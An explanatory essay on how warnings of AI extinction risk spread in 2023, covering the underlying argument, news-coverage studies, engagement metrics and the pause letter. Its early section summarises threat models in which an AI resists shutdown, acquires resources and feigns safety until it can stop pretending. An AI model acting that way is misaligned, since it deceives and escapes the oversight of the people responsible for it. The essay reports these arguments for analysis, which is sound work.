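# How AI extinction risk reached a mass audience in 2023, and what engagement data can show about it

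## The worry about AI catastrophe before 2023, and what counts as reaching a mass audience

Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For about two decades, a small circle of researchers, philosophers and writers on internet forums argued about it, mostly with one another. Between the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2023, warnings about it reached front pages, a White House press briefing and heads of government. That spread is easy to document, but it is much harder to find out how many people took the warnings in or believed them, because most of the available numbers count articles published, videos started and posts scrolled past on a phone.

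### The argument

People who make the case start from capability, add a worry about goals, and end with loss of control.

In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, social skills included. He thought the jump from roughly human-level AI to that point might take days rather than years, because a system that is good at research can do research on its own design. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed this loop in 1965, and the usual name for it is an intelligence explosion. Even believers were unsure how fast it would run. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set two pressures against each other: every improvement makes the system a better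 AI researcher, and every improvement also uses up one of the easy ones. They found the rate hard to estimate and expected it to be high. (Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the group that published the paper, the Singularity Institute in San Francisco, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

Bostrom thought a superintelligence could have the sole aim of making as many paperclips as possible. High intelligence does not guarantee decent aims, so somebody has to build them in. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, described the difficulty mathematically. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that if an outcome depends on n variables and the designers' objective includes only k of them, with k smaller than n, an optimiser will often set the other n − k variables to extreme values. For example, a system asked only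 for the fastest possible drive to the airport would count any second gained as an improvement, even at the expense of the passenger's comfort or the safety of cyclists on the road. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

With ordinary software, somebody would notice the cyclists, stop the program and rewrite the objective. With a sufficiently capable system, the argument goes, nobody could, because whatever its goal is, the system achieves less of it while switched off and more of it with extra energy and computers. Russell concluded, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reproduces, that such a system will prefer to keep itself in existence and to acquire resources. Bostrom had already argued that a system will not choose to change its goal, because the change would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. He meant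 this as reassurance, since a friendly system would stay friendly, but the same reasoning applies to the paperclip maker. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that an unsafe system might imitate a safe one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

People need land, food and energy, and an AI system with other uses for those things could leave them without, even if it bore them no malice. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, asked a columnist whether they would go out of their way to stomp on an ant just for kicks. The columnist said no. But people still kill ants when they pour concrete over anthills, mostly without any grudge against them.

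Much of the resistance from AI researchers in the 2010s was about timing. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a long *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, collected their objections. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford thought AI was eons away. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, granted that the field would have to face the philosophical questions one day, but said that nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. ChatGPT came out seven years later. I think a better objection, which came from the debate itself, is that the argument depends on a chain of possibilities. Designers have to get the goal wrong, miss the mistake while they could still fix it, and then face a system strong enough to resist them. Bostrom conceded in his book that many of its points were probably wrong.

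The early advocates' proposals may surprise anyone who first met the subject in 2023. Bostrom ended his 2003 paper by advising people to build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, so that it could protect them from other threats such as advanced nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and colleagues doubted that anyone could enforce a restrictive treaty, and they planned papers, visiting fellowships and an annual summit. The audience for such a programme was a few hundred capable people and some donors, and hardly included the general public.

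### Headlines in 2014 and 2015

The first big push to reach general readers came in May 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking used the release of a Johnny Depp film to warn about AI in the *Independent*, a British newspaper. Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek also signed the article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They compared the response to AI to hearing that aliens would arrive in a few decades and promising only to leave the lights on. They wrote that little serious research on the problem was under way outside four non-profit institutes.

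Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer and became a best-seller. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter, remarking that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates recommended it too. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reported that in October Musk told an audience at MIT that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind. Hawking returned to the subject in December. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported that he said full AI "could spell the end of the human race" when asked about the new software he used to communicate.

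In the first days of 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks and whose leaders include Tegmark, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. The meeting led to an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, put the first signers at over 70, and the total later passed 8,000. Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, listed fifteen outlets that had covered the letter, including the BBC, the *Financial Times* and *Industry Week*, and announced a $10 million gift from Musk for research.

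The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. It calls for research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls" and does not use the word "extinction". The mild wording made it easy to sign, even for Etzioni, who called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex".

By November 2015 Khatchadourian saw clear limits to the interest. Most researchers who had become interested in the subject were focused on privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars, and headline writers had reduced the dispute to doom or a reprieve from it. Catastrophe did not become a regular topic in AI news either. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites a study by Chuan, Tsai and Cho of five large American newspapers from 2009 to 2018, a period that covers the whole episode. They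 found mostly business and technology stories.

A Dutch count suggests that press coverage was still sparse shortly before 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory, a small organisation that tries to get the subject into the press, found only seven articles on AI and existential risk in the Netherlands' national print media in 2021, excluding two op-eds it had placed itself. Those two were enough to exceed its target of raising coverage by 25 percent.

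The news story faded, but the worry, the money and the institutions remained. In *Prometheus Wired*, an essay in the *New Left Review*, Leonardo Impett describes a growing tendency, starting with Bostrom's book, to worry about AI where people had once worried about nuclear war and ecological collapse. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* describes Hawking speaking at the launch of a £10 million centre to study AI's future.

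So even advocates as famous as Hawking, Musk and Gates had not been enough on their own. I can only guess what was missing, but two differences from 2023 stand out. The 2015 letter contained only a request for research, with no demand that a newspaper reader could support or oppose. Readers also had nothing they could use to test the claim themselves, at a time when, in Khatchadourian's words, AI systems could "barely guide robots to open doors".

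### One reader, from reach to action

"Reaching a mass audience" can mean several things. Marieke, an invented example, is a pharmacist in Utrecht. On 31 May 2023, her newspaper carries a story about the extinction statement, a one-sentence warning that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the day before.

*Reach* is the number of times an item appears in front of people, or the number of people it appears in front of. The newspaper counts Marieke as a reader whether or not she gets as far as the story. A researcher who counts articles knows even less, only that an editor ran the piece. If a post about the statement appears on her phone while she is looking for a train time, and again in the evening when a friend shares it, the platform may well log two views. Views are a platform's own count of the times an item appeared or played, not of the people who saw it, and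 the counting rules differ between platforms. It is easy to confuse views with people. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, the *Fortune* editor Nick Lichtenberg (2026) reported over 100 million views of one post and some paragraphs later described them as over 100 million accounts.

The two Dutch op-eds ran in newspapers that claimed about 1.2 million readers between them. The Observatory also cited research in which 15 to 20 percent of readers changed their opinion after an op-ed, and about half of those changes lasted. Those percentages apply only to people who read the op-ed. Applying them to all 1.2 million newspaper readers gives a worthless estimate of 90,000 to 120,000 lasting converts.

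*Attention* is the time or effort that people spend. Marieke, for example, opens a twenty-minute video about the statement and leaves after five minutes. Analysts can estimate attention to a video in viewer-minutes by multiplying its views by its length and the average share watched. If the video has 100,000 views and people watch a quarter of it on average, the total is 500,000 viewer-minutes. This is more informative than the view count, but it doesn't show whether Marieke was listening closely or doing the dishes. She then types a question about AI and extinction into Google. Her search feeds into Google Trends, which scores a term's share of searches from 0 to 100 relative to that term's own peak. A score of 100 may therefore still represent very few searches. People can also type the same query because they are afraid, are writing a school essay or are looking for a film.

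Three weeks later a pollster calls Marieke and asks what could cause human extinction. She answers nuclear war and climate change. Every earlier measure counted her, but she isn't counted in unprompted *awareness*, the share of people who name AI themselves. The open-ended question is a strict test, since she would have recognised AI on a list.

The pollster then mentions AI, asking how worried she is that it could end humanity. She says she is somewhat worried, which counts as prompted *concern*. Her neighbour, who had never come across the idea before the pollster raised it, can give the same answer. Prompted concern can therefore be much higher than awareness, and a high figure for it is weak evidence that any particular warning reached people.

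*Belief* is also separate from worry. Marieke might worry about a disaster she gives a one-in-a-thousand chance, or think disaster likely and not worry about it. A pollster can ask her for a probability. It is harder to find out whether she understands the argument, because she may be imagining a robot rebellion, which Yudkowsky and colleagues dismissed as science fiction. To show that she understands, she would have to explain in her own words why a system might do harm without intending to.

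The last step is *action*, when she signs a petition, writes to a member of parliament, gives money or changes her vote. Organisers can count signatures precisely, but people act for many reasons, and some skip the earlier steps. Etzioni signed the 2015 letter even though he did not believe in the danger, so his signature is evidence of action but not of belief.

No data set follows a person like Marieke through every stage, from seeing a warning to signing a petition. The platform's viewers, the pollster's respondents and the petition's signers are different groups, so dividing signatures by views does not give the share of viewers whom a warning persuaded.

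Another question is what a person can say at work. The Overton window is the range of opinions that people can voice in public without losing standing. It is named after Joseph Overton, a policy analyst at a libertarian think tank in Michigan, who developed the idea in the 1990s. The window moves as fringe ideas become familiar. According to Lichtenberg, the claim that AI could cause extinction was mostly outside the window for years. That seems right for academics. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the topic had traditionally belonged to cranks and that scholars feared being taken for one. But Musk and Hawking voiced the claim in 2014 without any obvious loss of standing, so the window depended on who was speaking.

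The window can widen, so that more people feel free to speak, without anyone changing their mind. A wider window can also start to change minds for poor reasons. Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, who described an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep running into it. This process works equally well on true and false claims, so a warning's wide reach is not evidence for or against it.

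### Timeline, November 2022 to November 2023

- **30 November 2022:** The company OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI introduces GPT-4, a more capable model.
- **Late March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute's pause letter asks for a six-month halt to training systems stronger than GPT-4.
- **29 March 2023:** *TIME* publishes an article in which Yudkowsky calls for a shutdown of advanced AI development.
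- **30 March 2023:** A reporter raises Yudkowsky's warning at a White House press briefing.
- **1 May 2023:** News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has left Google and wants to speak freely about the risks.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- **30 October 2023:** President Joe Biden signs an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI.
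- **1–2 November 2023:** The British government hosts an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **17 November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.

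## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the rise in news coverage

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. Anyone could type in a question and get an answer in fluent prose. The argument about extinction had not changed, but people could now check its first step, that machines might become very capable, in a couple of minutes, without understanding neural networks or relying on a famous scientist's word.

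ChatGPT made extinction risk easier to take seriously, but using it did little to settle the disputed steps in the argument. Someone who asks it for a cover letter learns that software can write one, but not whether a far more capable system would pursue goals that conflict with human survival, or whether anyone could switch it off.

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, published a long conversation in which the bot wrote that it loved him and wanted to be alive. Other outlets reported "unhinged" messages. Microsoft soon limited each conversation to five exchanges.

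The Bing episode is weak evidence for the case that Bostrom and Russell had made. Their reasoning doesn't need a machine with feelings, and a program trained to continue text will readily continue a conversation about its secret desires in the style of science fiction. In the *Columbia Journalism Review* that spring, Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society complained of coverage that attributed thinking and knowing to a tool. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies journalism and computing at Northwestern University, spoke there of the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI. The episode was more relevant in showing that one of the world's largest software companies had released a product without foreseeing how it would behave, and had to restrict it within a fortnight.

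GPT-4 followed on 14 March. It accepted images as well as text, and OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind the first ChatGPT had scored around the bottom 10 percent. Microsoft confirmed the same day that the Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 from the start. Lay readers probably found the speed most striking, since GPT-4 had overtaken the earlier model in a single winter.

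### How many people used ChatGPT

Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT had passed one million users within days of its launch, a figure only OpenAI could check. The more famous figure, 100 million users in January 2023, was an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS, based on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. Such data can count a person twice if they use a laptop at work and a phone at home. A monthly total also counts someone who tried ChatGPT once the same as someone who used it every day.

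Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, reports that ChatGPT had 100 million active users about a year after its launch. That figure came from OpenAI and counted weekly users, while UBS's January estimate was for monthly users, so ChatGPT had continued to grow even though the two numbers are the same.

Despite ChatGPT's popularity, about half of the American voters in an April 2023 Fox News poll said they were not very or not at all familiar with programs like it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. These people still heard about the technology mainly through news coverage.

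### When the coverage took off

Journalists noticed ChatGPT at once, but the big increase in coverage came later. The Columbia Journalism Review piece drew on Media Cloud, a database of online news, and on an archive of American television. Online coverage picked up in January and February 2023, around the time BuzzFeed announced it would use ChatGPT to produce content, Microsoft changed Bing and Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard. Television stations began running stories nearly every day at about the same time. The business channel CNBC ran the most, ahead of the general cable news channels. So competition between companies drove much of the early coverage, and a viewer could have watched much of it without hearing that anyone feared extinction.

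Six months after its release, ChatGPT was getting roughly as much airtime as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked. It was already well ahead of virtual reality and deepfakes. Burrell suspected that reporters wrote so much about it partly because it could affect their own jobs. Paris Martineau, a technology reporter at *The Information*, blamed shrinking newsrooms that depend on search traffic and feel they must cover every angle, including sensational ones. Both explanations would apply to any exciting product, so the amount of coverage is a poor guide to how seriously editors took a particular danger.

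### Danger in the language of the news

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the closest study of how the text of the coverage changed. To capture the news that ordinary people run into, the researchers started with the 25 most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription. That left 18, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*, but not the *New York Times*. They used Google to collect articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. After removing duplicates and irrelevant pages, they had 5,846 articles containing 49,120 sentences about AI.

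The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a 6.4-fold increase rather than the tenfold rise given in the paper's abstract. The researchers mention signs that Google favours recent pages, which could make the growth look larger than it was.

To study the wording, the researchers used frame semantics, which describes sentences by the kinds of situation their words bring to mind. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", "warning" evokes the Warning frame, with the artists as the speaker and the use of AI-generated images as the topic. A program labelled 420,155 frames in the sentences about AI. The researchers then picked 19 frames connected with danger, such as Warning, Weapon, Theft and Catastrophe, and compared how common they were in each half of the year.

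Danger-related frames rose from 1.76 percent of all frames before ChatGPT's release to 2.19 percent afterwards, a relative increase of about a quarter. The change of 0.43 percentage points is modest, but with so many frames it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers' own counts also show which kinds of language grew:

| Frames in sentences about AI | Six months before | Six months after | Growth in number | Share before | Share after |
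|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames | 48,972 | 371,183 | 7.6 times | 100% | 100% |
| All danger-related frames | 861 | 8,146 | 9.5 times | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Warning | 37 | 845 | 23 times | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Risky situation | 116 | 1,644 | 14 times | 0.24% | 0.44% |
| Catastrophe | 65 | 442 | 6.8 times | 0.13% | 0.12% |

The share of warnings tripled, and the share of talk about risky situations nearly doubled. The Catastrophe frame grew more slowly than AI coverage as a whole. The shares of the frames for killing and destroying, which are also close to the idea of extinction, did not change by more than chance could explain. News sites therefore carried many more warnings about AI, but the language of disaster did not take up more of the text. Frames are only a rough measure of talk about extinction, because a sentence about "the end of humanity" need not contain any word that evokes Catastrophe,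 and a sentence that does may be about a flood that AI helped to predict.

Ryazanov and colleagues addressed part of that problem by having two people read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from after. In many of the other earlier sentences, it had a neutral role or helped against the danger. Much of the change came from concrete worries such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent in one reader's coding and from 16 to 30.5 percent in the other's. Some of these presumably concerned extinction, but the coding has no separate category for it.

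The change also cannot all be credited to ChatGPT, because the second half of the sample runs to 31 May 2023 and includes the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the first headlines about the extinction statement. The researchers do not claim to have shown a cause. They found that sentences about AI increasingly included quotations and mentioned people in positions of power, such as executives and lawmakers. This trend would have suited a campaign that relied on well-known names.

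### Volume and share

The table shows that the number of danger-related frames in the news rose 9.5-fold, while their share rose by a quarter. Most of the increase came from growth in the total amount of text about AI, which rose 7.6-fold. Multiplying that by the 1.25-fold rise in share gives about 9.5 times as many danger frames.

Suppose a newspaper prints 1,000 articles a month. Before ChatGPT, 40 of them are about AI, and 2 of those mention extinction. A few months later, 240 are about AI, and 12 of those mention extinction. The number of articles that mention extinction has grown sixfold, but their share of AI coverage is still 5 percent.

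Suppose one subscriber follows technology closely and reads ten AI articles a month. This person comes across the extinction claim about once every two months, both before and after ChatGPT's release. Another subscriber reads 100 articles a month, picked more or less at random from the whole paper. This reader comes across the claim about once every five months before the release and slightly more than once a month afterwards. The second reader could reasonably feel that everyone has suddenly started talking about the end of the world, even though the share of AI articles that mention it has not changed.

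Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, and the fear of extinction mostly concerns systems at least that capable. Ryazanov and colleagues found 15 articles that mentioned AGI before ChatGPT's release and 100 afterwards, about 1.9 percent of the articles in each period. They had thought the share might rise, but they note that growth in proportion to overall coverage could still explain why the idea became more visible.

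The better measure depends on the question. Volume is more useful for judging whether a warning reached a mass audience, because most people don't seek out news about AI. Share better shows whether journalists had come to see AI mainly as a threat to human survival, and the evidence on that is fairly clear.

### How much of AI coverage was about extinction

The broadest estimate comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered English-language articles on AI published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and could download the text of 42,853. They used GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 that reported at least one negative effect of AI and to sort those effects into categories. Existential risks, which included human extinction, loss of control over AI systems and AI with goals contrary to human interests, appeared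 in 7.24 percent of those 16,312 articles.

Harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6 percent. Legal and rights-related harms, such as invasions of privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9 percent. Environmental harm was the least common of the six categories the researchers reported, at 1.86 percent.

The 7.24 percent is a share of the articles about harm, not of all AI news. It represents about 1,180 articles, less than 3 percent of the 42,853 that the team downloaded. The researchers kept only categories in which GPT-4o had found at least 70 percent of the items that human coders had placed there, but in some of these it also wrongly included many other items. It is safer to read the figure as between 5 and 10 percent of the articles about harm. Paywalls and dead links kept the team from almost three quarters of the articles it wanted, so specialist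 and subscription newspapers are probably underrepresented.

The study pools 34 months of coverage, so it cannot show whether the share jumped in the spring of 2023 and then fell again. A burst of extinction stories in May and June of that year would barely move the average. Allaham and colleagues conclude that news media seemed more concerned with present, tangible harms than with what public figures were saying about superintelligence. That is right for the period as a whole, but extinction could still have led the news for a few weeks.

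Existential risks appeared in 9.1 percent of right-leaning outlets' articles about harm and 6.8 percent of left-leaning outlets'. The share also varied by region. It was 9.0 percent in Europe and the Middle East, 6.7 percent in North America, and lowest in Africa. The most dramatic figure in the study is 23.1 percent for right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but the sample contains very few articles from them. Three articles out of thirteen would give that percentage.

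The same three researchers looked at American politics more closely in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers six countries and sorts 7,893 American articles by the political leaning of the outlet. It does not separate out existential risk, because it puts extinction in the same category as ordinary failures of AI systems, such as a chatbot with weak safeguards. The examples it quotes suggest that, within this category, right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on systems that were unreliable or easy to misuse. This fits with the gap between 9.1 and 6.8 percent, but it is hardly independent confirmation, since the team collected both samples from the same news database over the same period.

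Extinction warnings were a minority of Swedish opinion articles about AI, even though opinion writers, unlike news reporters, can make an argument without waiting for something to happen. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 opinion articles that mentioned AI, of which only 74 were mainly about it. Three readers sorted those 74 by their main argument. Eleven concerned long-term risk, which included both hypothetical scenarios and threats to humanity's existence. Another 31 concerned short-term risk, such as unreliable facial recognition, and 32 made no argument about risk.

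Articles of every kind became more frequent from January 2023. Those on short-term risk increased most, and those on long-term risk rose modestly. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the extinction debate had crowded out attention to present harms, as some critics feared. The numbers are too small to settle the question for Sweden, let alone other countries.

Academics wrote eight of those eleven articles, someone in industry wrote one, and people who worked in both wrote two. None were by politicians, campaign groups or academic computer scientists, although academic computer scientists contributed 13 times to the articles on short-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the eleven, and in a sample this small, one frequent writer can look like a trend.

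Broader categories can produce much higher figures. Pedersen examined ChatGPT coverage in the Canadian *Globe and Mail* and *The Economist* up to 20 May 2023, and kept 55 articles that touched on education. A theme called "Vulnerability, Fear, and Existential Risk" appeared in 19 of them, or about a third. That theme can include professors' worries that have nothing to do with people dying, so the share isn't comparable with the 7.24 percent, which rests on a different definition.

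### Alarm and optimism

Ryazanov and colleagues described coverage after ChatGPT as more cautious and even alarmist. In *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, however, Paluch (2026) measured the tone of 14,752 whole articles from 14 American outlets and found no reliable overall shift when ChatGPT came out. Over the seven years, the tone became slightly more negative, while language about the future became more positive.

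The two results conflict less than they seem to. Paluch compared the month before the release with the month after it, so the comparison ended before the Bing episode, GPT-4 and the pause letter. The search also required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so it missed articles that used only the name ChatGPT. And an article can be positive overall and still quote someone who warns of disaster.

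News coverage of AI had long been mostly positive and framed in economic terms, according to a review of 30 earlier studies cited in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. But in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a critic who had written a book about the backlash against social media describes the panic over AI as far more extreme. That impression may be correct. A critic who reads widely will notice a steep rise in frightening stories, but may miss an equally steep rise in stories about office software.

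### What a count of articles leaves out

A news archive doesn't show who read an article, and even the number of articles depends on how repeats are counted. Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 complete or near-complete duplicates from the 15,539 pages they first retrieved. That makes sense for a study of language, but it hides some of a story's reach, because each reprint can find new readers. Keeping repeats, however, can add dozens of articles to a count when many newspapers report the same remark, even if it contains no new argument. On 8 June 2023, a University of Nottingham blogger searched a news database for "existential risk" together with AI and found more than 2,000 articles. Many newspapers had just reported a remark by an adviser to the British prime minister that AI could become powerful enough within two years to kill many people.

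A count also treats a front-page story and a passing mention alike. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 that contained a term related to AI. The articles averaged 789 words, of which an average of only 84 were within two sentences of such a term. AI was a side issue in a typical article. The researchers still found that whether to slow down or speed up AI development was a central part of one of the three main debates about the technology, which a keyword count would not have shown.

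The most serious gap in article counts is that they don't show what the writer thought of the claim. On 18 February 2023 the Swedish newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* published an opinion article that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and called AI a major existential risk. Six days later it ran another whose title translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". A search for articles on the dangers of AI could easily count both. The Nottingham blogger describes a cartoon in which a woman reads a newspaper with the headline "AI could destroy humanity", and the man beside her replies, "Doing our job already". People who laughed at the cartoon had heard the warning but may not have believed it.

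## March 2023: the pause letter and the TIME article

Two weeks after OpenAI introduced GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's 2015 open letter had asked for research. The new letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public on the 28th.

### What the letter asked for

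The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every key developer. If the companies could not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors checking the work, so that any system that followed the rules would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, and companies could keep selling what they had already released.

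The pause letter's limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", is vague when applied to a system that nobody has trained yet. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests a workable version, a cap on the amount of computation used in a training run. As a precedent, it cites the biologists who halted some of their own recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and agreed on rules for doing such work safely at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. Unlike those biologists, most people who signed the pause letter were asking others to stop their work.

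The letter presents the risks as questions about whether to let machines fill our information channels with propaganda, to automate all jobs, even the fulfilling ones, to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and to risk losing control of civilisation. Somebody who cared only about fake news or lost jobs could therefore find a reason to sign. The word "extinction" does not appear, and "existential" appears only in the titles of cited works. The organisers also listed policies they wanted from governments, including a regulator for AI, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

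### Counting and checking the signatures

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting several experts, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. The other signers had no part in drafting it. They included Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the American politician Andrew Yang. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had signed, but nobody from OpenAI had.

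Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatures on the letter on 29 March, and two days later Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800. Vice reported more than 30,000, presumably because its figure included signatures that had not yet been checked. In August 2026 the institute's page showed 31,810.

Signatures needed checking because people had shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters had filled in the form. The early list included Sam Altman, whose own company was being asked to pause, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, whose entry misspelled "People's Republic". Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported false entries for Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, told the outlet that staff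 had removed Altman and Gates and tightened their checks; Altman's name then reappeared.

The institute stopped adding names to the public list while it verified them. It told Vice that it had confirmed all signers "through direct communication", but in its FAQ it vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

Even if every signature were genuine, the list would count only people who heard of the letter and chose to sign it. Nobody recorded how many read the letter and declined, so the total can't show what share of readers agreed. In September 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and by August 2026 it had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. The increase could reflect growing alarm or a better-publicised campaign, so it doesn't prove that opinion has changed.

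### What signers meant

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers why they had signed. The two MIT students emailed 143 of them, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole text.

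Most of these signatories wanted to get somebody's attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter would give companies cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Others wanted to alert the public. They worried about convincing falsehoods, people becoming attached to chatbots, jobs and the power of a few companies. Some feared extinction. James Koppel argued that if powerful AI had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity, nobody should build it.

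These interviews are good evidence that a signature need not express belief in extinction, but poor evidence of how often it does. Only about a quarter of the people whom Struckman and Kupiec approached took part. If the "large majority" was 27 of the 37, it was still less than a fifth of the 143. The institute had also personally invited many of these early signers, often prominent researchers, and the thousands who later found the form for themselves may have been more frightened or less. (Struckman and Kupiec, who acknowledge the bias in their sample, put the total number of signatures above 50,000. Unverified names probably explain most of the difference from the institute's figure.)

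In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter on pacing the technology, and their views again differed from the text they had signed. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that he had talked to many of them and that "they don't want a pause". He said they were concerned about how the technology was advancing, and that the companies wanted the option of pausing later.

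### Objections from researchers cited in the letter

The first work cited in the letter's footnotes is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots". Its authors included the linguist Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell (formerly of Google) and Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Within days, they objected to the letter in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that the harms of AI are already here and result from what people and companies do with it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

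Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and drew the discussion towards imaginary digital minds. Gebru pointed out on Twitter that the organisers wanted to halt systems more powerful than GPT-4 while leaving many concerns about GPT-4 itself unaddressed. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring harms happening now was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

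Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The institute made the same point in its FAQ, where it listed discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage among its concerns and mentioned its support for the European Union's AI Act. This is a fair answer to the charge that the organisers did not care about present harms. Liability rules and audits would help someone whom a biased system had denied a loan as well as someone worried about superintelligence. But the reply does not answer Gebru's objection, because the letter's only immediate demand concerned future systems, and a company could have met it in full without changing the products it was selling. Whether talk of extinction draws public attention away from present harms is a separate, empirical question.

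Tegmark's defence of the citation is weaker. He told Reuters that citing someone meant only that they endorsed that sentence. The sentence is the letter's first, which states that research has shown that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. Bender objected to exactly this use of her paper, which was about the language models of 2020 and the companies building them. She wrote that the risks had never been about AI that was too powerful.

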